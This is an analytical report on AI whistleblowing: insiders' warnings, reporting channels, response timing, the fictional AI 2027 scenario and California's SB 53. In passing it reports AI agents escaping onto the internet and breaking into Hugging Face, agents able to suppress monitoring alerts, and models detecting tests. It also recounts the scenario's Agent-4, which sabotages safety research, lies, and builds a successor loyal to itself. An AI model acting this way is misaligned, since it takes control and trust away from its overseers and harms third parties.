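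Liu reports that Engels thought AI systems were becoming less aligned, meaning less inclined to do what people intend. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued nearly the opposite, that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, even if the lapses do more damage. An evaluator could check these claims by running the same tests on successive models. The results would need careful interpretation, because Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. Liu adds that many of the alarming behaviours appeared in extreme situations that researchers had constructed.

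On 12 September, the day after Benton's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its models, which is close to what Benton wanted. The resignations may have helped prompt these moves, as Coxon's post alone had more than 115 million views within days. But the industry was already reacting to the July hacks and to the employees' petition, which Nolan says more than 1,300 people signed, so it is unclear how much the resignations added.

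David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years, was unusually well qualified to judge its safety process. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026).

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages from TechCrunch's report. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that a single mistake cannot cause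 a disaster.

Robinson's example was the Hugging Face attack, which was already public. It fits his argument well, because flaws in a single internal service were enough to let the agents escape. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents supports the claim that failures recur, but it doesn't show that they are getting larger, because the total doesn't include severity or dates.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. In the same week it shelved the launch of its next Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This counts somewhat against Robinson's picture of a company rushing from one launch to the next, although a company might also cancel one launch because people are watching it closely.

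Saunders's testimony therefore contained a more valuable disclosure than any of the three later warnings, even though those came from people in senior or specialised roles. Casey Newton's complaint in 2024 that the right-to-warn signers gave too few details also applies to the later warnings. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of the lack of detail, but Coxon's answer about Anthropic suggests that some of these people had no hidden scandal to report and were frightened by things the public could already see.

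### Who exposes wrongdoing in other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, ahead of the media (13%), auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%). Money made a large difference. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

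The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. In the 2024 edition, which covered 1,921 cases, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds and employees supplied 52% of the tips, so employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the cases (0.43 × 0.52). That is close to the economists' figure, though the samples differ a great deal. The examiners mostly see employees stealing from their employer, who wants to know about it as the victim, whereas a company that is itself doing something dangerous may not want to know.

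By these figures, employees expose more fraud than any single official watchdog, but most exposed fraud comes to light in other ways. Neither study could include undetected fraud.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Only 13% reported anonymously. Over time, the whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent recipients outside the organisation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half of them, and four received death threats. Cases with enough public information to study are likely to be the dramatic ones, so ordinary reports may be less eventful.

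AIWI found a similar pattern in six AI and technology cases with publicly known whistleblowers. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and by AIWI's count the company made some change in every case. Google executives blocked a paper on AI ethics that Timnit Gebru's managers had approved, and the company pushed her out. AIWI says her case contributed to a responsible AI unit at Google. But AIWI also counts limited changes. In another of the six cases, the company kept selling the product and updated certain safety features.

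Fraud reports are an imperfect guide to warnings about dangerous AI. Fraud has already happened when someone reports it, it leaves financial records, and the law defines it. A court or a corrected set of accounts can usually settle later whether the whistleblower was right. An engineer who warns that a model will escape human control is predicting something that may never happen. If the company then adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the warning was needed. The fraud studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how often insiders would expose a stolen model or a faked test result, but they provide very little evidence about how well insiders forecast.

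### Whether AI staff know and trust their reporting channels

The evidence on this is qualitative. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said they were poorly informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". An employee who worries that even asking about the procedures will attract attention is unlikely to use them early.

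AIWI has designed an anonymous survey that could measure this. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. Coventry University helped to develop the questions. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer. Respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but will make it hard to tell whether the distrust is concentrated at one or two companies. People who already distrust their employer may also be keener to take part.

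### Who would be left to notice and speak

Secrecy within a company reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

If each person who knows about a danger independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, a report is almost certain when 500 people know. The chance of a report falls to 33% with 20 people and about 10% with five. The 2% is invented, and real colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows why a company can suppress warnings just by telling fewer people, without threatening anyone. Members of a small group are also easier to identify as the source, which would make each of them less likely to report.

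The best reply is that training and running a frontier model takes many people, and a company that stops them from sharing information with each other slows its own work. If Saunders was right that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4, OpenAI was nowhere near that secretive. Staff who lose access can also report the loss, which would show a regulator where to look, though it would not reveal the danger itself.

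Automation makes the problem worse because an AI agent that replaces a researcher removes a potential witness. Agents can work faster than people can read, and OpenAI has admitted that some of its own agents could suppress monitoring alerts. But agents leave records in a way that human colleagues do not, and Hugging Face relied on such records to reconstruct the attack. A single employee with access to these logs might see more than a whole team could have seen before, but only if the company keeps complete logs and gives someone time to read them.

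Pay and loyalty affect who speaks up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Even without a threat, the engineer may feel torn between personal values and loyalty to colleagues. The most worried employees may also leave, as half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff did by Kokotajlo's count, and so not be there to notice the next problem.

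Hubinger and Marks are the best counterexample, since they spoke under their own names while Anthropic employed them. Their case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their chief executive was about to express similar fears, and publicly agreeing that AI is dangerous is much easier than reporting that one's own manager hid a test result.

### Whether outsiders would believe them

People assume that employees with shares will keep quiet, and they distrust those who speak out after selling. According to ifanr, after Robinson's essay some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. The request is fair, but disclosure would not show whether a warning is true. Critics who still hold shares in the company are more believable because they are arguing against their own interest. Coxon gave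 up his Anthropic equity and kept some in OpenAI, and he criticised both companies.

Outsiders may also reject the assumptions that safety researchers share. Many of these researchers chose the job because they already feared advanced AI, so their fear is weak evidence that they found something alarming at work. By 2024, prominent scientists outside their circle, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, had dismissed talk of extinction as overhyped, Fortune reported.

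But the fear extends beyond safety teams. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Robinson's argument also rests on fewer special assumptions than most. A reader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still agree that a company whose software has broken into another company should have more than one barrier. And whether a report of stolen model weights is true doesn't depend on what the whistleblower believes about extinction.

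Earlier alarms make each new one less credible. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He made only vague references to the company and did not explain why he was leaving, so readers could not act on the warning. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards, according to CNN (2026).

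Probability theory explains why vague alarms count for so little. What matters is how much likelier a warning is when the danger is real than when it is not. Take invented figures again, and suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious danger. If some researcher would resign with a general warning 90% of the time when the danger exists, and 60% of the time when it doesn't, one more resignation should raise the estimate only to

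(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%.

Now suppose an employee produces a genuine internal test record showing the danger. Perhaps that would happen 30% of the time if the danger were real, and 1% of the time if it were not, because someone had misread the record. The estimate then rises to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

A warning about the next ten years can still be right even if nothing happens in the first two, as people who keep giving such warnings can reply. But this means that listeners cannot learn from experience whom to trust. Warnings with dates and details avoid this problem. For example, if Saunders had privately given the senators a list of the security holes, their staff could have checked within weeks whether he was right.

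## Whether a warning would come in time to act on

A warning can be true and believed and still come too late. Between the danger and the response there are six stages:

1. The danger arises.
2. An insider notices it.
3. The insider decides to speak.
4. The report reaches someone who might help.
5. That person checks it.
6. Someone with authority acts.

A warning comes in time if all this happens before the harm becomes irreversible. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff noticed agents on the internet around 26 May 2026, and the attack began on 11 July. Preventing it therefore meant getting from stage 3 to stage 6 in about 46 days. As far as the public knows, nobody told an outsider. After OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, California took another 118 days to sue.

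Whistleblower law mostly affects stages 3 and 4. It can make an employee less afraid to speak and specify whom she can contact, but it cannot make a danger visible sooner, and it doesn't give the recipient staff or the power to stop a company.

### A quick channel and a slow remedy

A whistleblower law gives employees a channel for warnings and a remedy for retaliation, and the channel is much faster. An engineer can email the attorney general's office tonight, and an official can read the message tomorrow. If the company fires her for it, recovering her job or lost pay may take years, but that does not delay the warning she has already sent.

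The SEC's programme, which pays people for useful tips about securities violations, also responds much faster than it pays. Its whistleblower office typically returns calls within three business days, as the SEC (2024) told Senator Grassley in a letter. SEC figures in Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* put the median time from opening an investigation to filing a case at 21.6 months in fiscal year 2020, and the average for complex financial fraud and disclosure cases at 34 months. After a successful case, tipsters waited more than a year on average for a decision on their award, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). Before late 2019, they had waited nearly four years.

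A payment that arrives years later can still encourage someone to report now. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and it pays less to people who waited too long to report. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that 48 people received awards that year and that the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay.

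Protection against retaliation can work in the same way, although the odds of winning usually matter more than the wait. Suppose an engineer expects that a successful claim would repay everything she lost, but only two years after her dismissal. If she values money a year from now 5% less than money today, the wait reduces the value of that repayment by about 10%. A one in four chance of winning reduces its expected value by 75%.

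The wait matters much more to someone who needs her salary for rent, or whose visa depends on the job. OSHA acknowledges in its 2027 budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards, because they fear investigations of their claims will take too long.

### How long cases take and how often employees win

OSHA's open whistleblower cases were 151 days old on average in fiscal year 2025, down from more than 180 the year before, after special teams worked through the oldest ones. That average covers only unfinished cases, so it does not measure how long a case takes from start to finish. If complaints arrive at a steady rate, an average age of 151 days could mean that a typical case takes up to about 300.

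Some cases have taken far longer. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed 75 investigations from OSHA's Region IX, which includes California. Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* reports that 66 of them exceeded the legal time limit by an average of 634 days. All but three contained errors in essential steps, and one of the most common involved contacting the person who had complained.

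Most complainants do not win. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* gives OSHA's results for 2014:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 2% |
| Settled, with OSHA or through another authority | about 23% |
| Withdrawn by the employee | 22% |
| Moved to a federal court | 3% |
| Dismissed | 51% |

Results were similar seven years earlier. GAO found that 21% of the complaints closed in fiscal year 2007 ended in the complainant's favour, though it thought the true figure might be nearer 19%. Nearly all of these favourable outcomes were settlements. So about a fifth to a quarter of complainants got something, usually by settling with the employer and without any official finding that they were right.

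These rates are at best a rough guide for AI staff, because they are old and mostly concern workplace safety. Of the 3,649 cases OSHA completed in fiscal year 2023, only 114 came under Sarbanes-Oxley, the existing federal law most like the one AI employees have asked for. Some dismissed complaints were presumably weak, so an engineer with good documents would probably have better odds than average.

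The SEC's success rate looks higher, but it covers claims for awards, which reward people for information rather than compensate them for losing a job. Between October 2020 and April 2024, the SEC issued 305 orders granting awards and 549 denying them, so 36% of the orders were favourable. People can claim an award only after the SEC has won a large case, and most tips never lead to one.

### What can change in 180 days

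Sarbanes-Oxley makes employees wait 180 days before they can go to court, which is fairly short compared with the 210 or 365 days under some other federal laws, according to J. J. Keller's *Results of the investigation*. The main AI whistleblower bill in Congress would also set the wait at 180 days.

AI can change a great deal in that time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27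 hours for public models.

A wait of 180 days is about 5.9 months, or 1.6 doublings. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(5.9 / 3.6) ≈ 3.1.

If an employee lost her job when the best public models could do 27-hour tasks, the best models would be able to do tasks of about 84 hours by the time she could go to court. That is an increase from about three and a half eight-hour workdays to more than ten.

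The next table repeats the calculation for other waits. The right-hand column uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2024.

| Wait | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 180 days | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 365 days | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 21.6 months (median SEC investigation in 2020) | 64 times | 8.5 times |

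The longer waits assume that the trend continues, but it may not. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's November figure still implies growth of about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not started by then.

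These numbers are better read as a measure of how quickly the employee's knowledge goes out of date than of how late her warning is, since she may have sent it on the first day. After six months outside the company, she can describe a model that its staff have probably stopped using. A court order returning her to work within weeks, as California's SB 1047 might have allowed, would keep a witness inside the company as well as restoring her salary.

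A horizon three times as long does not make a model three times as dangerous. The tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly software tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge increase in ability, or the reverse. Some dangers barely depend on the horizon. For example, a warning that a thief has copied a model's weights is urgent whether or not the next model is better.

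### The leak in *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a whistleblower exposes the fictional company OpenBrain, so it can serve as a thought experiment about timing.

| Month in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. A few dozen officials know what it can do. |
| February | OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. |
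| May | The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. |
| August | A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. They agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. |
| September | Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Safety staff circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using it. |
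| October | A whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. |

The leak comes about a month after the memo. By then Agent-4 has made algorithmic research about 50 times faster, so that month brings roughly four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about two years of overall progress.

Congress responds with subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

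*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, which finally persuades the company to shut it down.

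Both endings follow the same leak, but they diverge because two votes change. So in the scenario, a warning gives people a chance to decide but doesn't determine their choice.

A legally protected report to the government in September might have triggered the new shutdown plan a month before the leak. Officials had known for months how capable the models were, but they lacked evidence that Agent-4 was working against its makers, and in August OpenBrain had assured the President that its systems were fully obedient. The report would have contradicted that assurance. But the evidence was circumstantial, and in the race ending officials heard it directly from the researchers and still voted to continue.

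In *AI 2027*, Congress and America's allies had much more to learn from a warning. An employee who told a congressional committee about Agent-2 in the spring could have prompted the subpoenas months earlier, when research was moving far more slowly. She would have needed to do so before May, when OpenBrain began removing people it thought might talk. Even then, a confidential report would not have created the "immense public pressure" that contributed to the vote to slow down.

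A slow remedy would have made almost no difference. In the race ending, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about three months after the memo. If OpenBrain had fired the memo's lead author in mid-September, a 180-day rule would have kept her from going to court until March 2028.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo for an employee to leak.

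### Who could act on a warning

A common objection is that a warning is useless if no agency has the staff or the power to respond. OSHA would investigate whether a company had punished an engineer, not whether her model was dangerous. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while complaints rose, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The 2027 budget request would cut that staff to 76 and send cases under 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower statutes to a new Office of Civil Rights. That office, which has no record of handling such cases, would probably also receive complaints under a new AI law.

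The SEC has a larger operation, but it is under strain. In fiscal year 2023, its intake office had 22 full-time attorneys and about 18 other staff to process more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals, or around seven per attorney each working day. The law firm Outten & Golden reports that the SEC's headcount fell by 17% in fiscal year 2025, while whistleblower tips rose 8% to 27,000. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, and more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, tips grew by more than a third.

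Whoever receives a warning needs the legal power to make a company stop, as well as expertise. California's attorney general investigated OpenAI under general laws and then had to ask a court to order changes. This process may work against a company that keeps making the same mistake, but it is too slow to stop a particular test.

The best reply to the objection is that a warning can create the political will an agency lacks. Publicity has sometimes worked quickly. Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024, and six days later the company began releasing former staff from them. But that was a small concession compared with stopping work on its best model. The Hugging Face attack led to state investigations within a few months, but Congress had still not passed a whistleblower law for AI employees.

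Legislators are most willing to protect confidential reports to officials, but political pressure comes mainly from what the public hears. If the reports go to a committee that can hold hearings, or to an attorney general who can publish a redacted complaint, the public could still learn of the warning.

The company itself can respond fastest. On 27 June, OpenAI staff could have stopped the test run that had set off an alert, without asking any court or agency. When a danger may cause harm within days, a colleague with authority to halt the work is a better person to warn first than a regulator. If that colleague refuses, the employee needs someone else to warn immediately, which is a reason to let her report outside the company without waiting for an internal process to finish.

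### If progress is slower

*AI 2027* says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly than in its scenario. At the slowest pace, the three months between the memo and the loss of control would become fifteen. That is long enough for a dismissed employee to reach a court and for an agency to hire people who can check her claims. It might also be long enough for a legislature to act, though the median SEC investigation in 2020 took longer.

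Slower progress also gives victims, auditors and evaluators more time to find the problem, so any single insider matters less. Short timelines make the public more dependent on insiders but leave less time to act on what they report. A reporting channel should therefore be most valuable between the extremes, when employees learn of a danger months before outsiders do and the authorities can act within those months.

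If progress is very fast, officials would need to work out more of the response in advance, including who receives a report, who can test the model the same day, and what result would justify stopping it. A reporting channel can also help even if no one uses it, because a manager who knows that any tester may lawfully call the attorney general has a reason to give the testers another week.

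## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, some testers in California have had a legal right to report a dangerous model to the attorney general. The right comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar AI safety laws. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but they treat whistleblowers differently.

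SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies have crossed the computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

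### What employees may report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects reports of certain dangers and reports of violations.

A danger qualifies if it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

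- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A report can be protected even if the developer has broken no law. For example, a tester who belongs to the group of employees described below is now protected if she reports that a model can give extremely effective help with a biological weapon, even if releasing the model would be legal. She had no such protection in 2024.

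Many serious dangers still fall outside the definition. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they came from separate incidents. The act also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, and a fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

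To meet this test, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists, and the law protects her even if the disaster never happens. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, therefore overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball." But LawAI reasonably expects the threshold to discourage people. An engineer who has seen a model escape its test environment would still find it hard to say whether the next escape could do $900 million of damage or $1.1 billion.

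The protection for reporting violations may prove more useful, because employees can use it without estimating how many people a model might kill. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance. If a developer's framework requires a month of testing and managers allow only a week, an employee can now report a violation of state law. Before SB 53, the company would only have broken a promise.

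However, each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to violate. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

### Who qualifies, and whom they may tell

SB 53 gives its new protections to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of "critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident:

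- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

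It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since their job is to prevent theft of the model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the staff who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, and until it does, employees near the boundary can't be sure the law covers them.

The law lets covered employees report catastrophic risks, which can exist before anyone is hurt. A separate list of four kinds of incident determines which employees are covered. The San Francisco Public Press appears to have misread this list. It reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, because three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm.

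A covered employee may report to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "a federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. LawAI also finds no explicit protection for telling the public, even when the danger is imminent.

The attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on them, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. SB 1047 would have let officials publish a redacted complaint when the public interest required it, so the public is much less likely to hear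 a particular warning under SB 53.

### Three people with the same information

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and managers decide to release it with weak safeguards. The company's framework might forbid or allow this release.

SB 53 protects a risk assessor who ran the tests, whether she reports that the release violates the framework or that a release the framework allows is dangerous. She may go to the attorney general without telling her manager first, but the law does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper instead.

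An engineer who makes the company's training software run faster has seen the same results, but assessing risk is not part of his job. If the release violates the framework, he can report the violation under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly preserves. But if the framework allows the release, he has no clear protection for reporting the danger, which was also true of most AI staff in 2024. He could ask the risk assessor to report it, and he might argue in court that his duties make him a covered employee.

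SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making reports protected by the act or by section 1102.5. The ban does not apply to other employees' contracts, so a confidentiality agreement could also leave the engineer unsure of his rights, even when the company has broken the law.

A contractor hired to attack the model and find its weaknesses has no protection under either statute, unless a court decides that she is an employee. LawAI thinks this argument could work for contractors on long, full-time engagements with one company. The argument would be harder to make for someone at an outside testing organisation. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, warn that a developer could use a nondisclosure agreement to stop such an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, about a catastrophic risk.

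### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. As SB 1047 would have required, the person who reported gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them of wrongdoing. This partly meets the right-to-warn signers' demand for an anonymous route to the board, but it leaves out the independent organisation they also wanted to receive reports.

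LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the act. It does not explain what makes a process "reasonable", so a company might have it run by its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. Nor does it explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. SB 53 may therefore not protect a sincere employee with thin evidence if the company works out who she is.

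If the company dismisses the risk assessor three weeks after she calls the attorney general and blames a reorganisation, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This helps her a great deal, because most of the evidence about the company's motives is in its own files.

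She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the company's treatment of her would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

A successful plaintiff can recover damages and attorney's fees. But the penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's safety and disclosure rules. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. For a company that size, the risk of a lawsuit and a court order matters much more than the fine.

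SB 53 does not mention vested equity, the source of OpenAI's leverage over departing staff in 2024. A court would probably consider it retaliation if a company cancelled a covered employee's shares because she had reported to the attorney general, but the act would not protect her if the company threatened to cancel them because she had criticised it in public. The act's definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees either.

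In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless praises the requirement that developers inform employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending a written one every year. This requirement addresses a problem, since many of the AI staff interviewed for the campaign to publish whistleblowing policies did not know how to report a concern.

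### What the late amendments removed

SB 53 covered more people until the last weeks before it passed. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, the protected group shrank to employees responsible for critical safety risks. An expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

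The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing contractors, the amendments:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million
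- limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm
- made assessments of risk from internal use confidential, with only summaries going to the state

Several of these changes also weaken the whistleblower protections indirectly, because an employee can report a violation only if the law imposes a duty on the company. For example, if a developer loses control of a model but nobody is hurt, the event may not count as a reportable incident, so the developer would not break the law by staying silent.

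Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were covered, more might use the protections unfairly against the companies. He also wanted to protect trade secrets and to spare companies from being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

The worry about publicity seems weak, because the law protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and keeps the official reports out of public records. Gandhi's point about unfair complaints is stronger, because an employee who expects to lose her job for poor performance has a reason to make a safety report first, so that the company would have to justify the dismissal in court. But the law already guards against this by requiring reasonable cause, and according to the San Francisco Public Press,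 the laws for aviation, motor vehicle and rail workers cover any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

It is unclear who asked for each change. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details, but his communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. In CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode also said that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. After the 2024 veto, the sponsors had good reason to accept a narrower bill that Newsom would sign.

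### California's first year

No employee is publicly known to have reported a danger under SB 53. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because employees' reports are confidential and the attorney general's first annual report is not due until January 2027. That report may give little more than totals, and a low total could mean that AI companies behave well, that few employees qualify, or that staff do not trust the state to help.

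Ganz and Koch cite some evidence of distrust. In a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier developer was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and critics of the companies or the government may have been more willing to take part. More encouragingly, Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

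In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, states that the attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules. The attack had caused no known deaths or injuries, and far less than $1 billion in damage.

The law might not have protected someone at OpenAI who reported the agents' behaviour in May or June. Sayidali and colleagues call an employee's position in such a case unclear. A covered employee could have argued that agents able to escape onto the internet might later cause a catastrophe, or that OpenAI was violating its own framework. Both arguments are plausible, but neither was certain to succeed. After the attack, any employee could have sought protection under section 1102.5 by arguing that breaking into Hugging Face was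 illegal, but a report at that point would have come too late to prevent the attack.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, preferring federal rules, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such an incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

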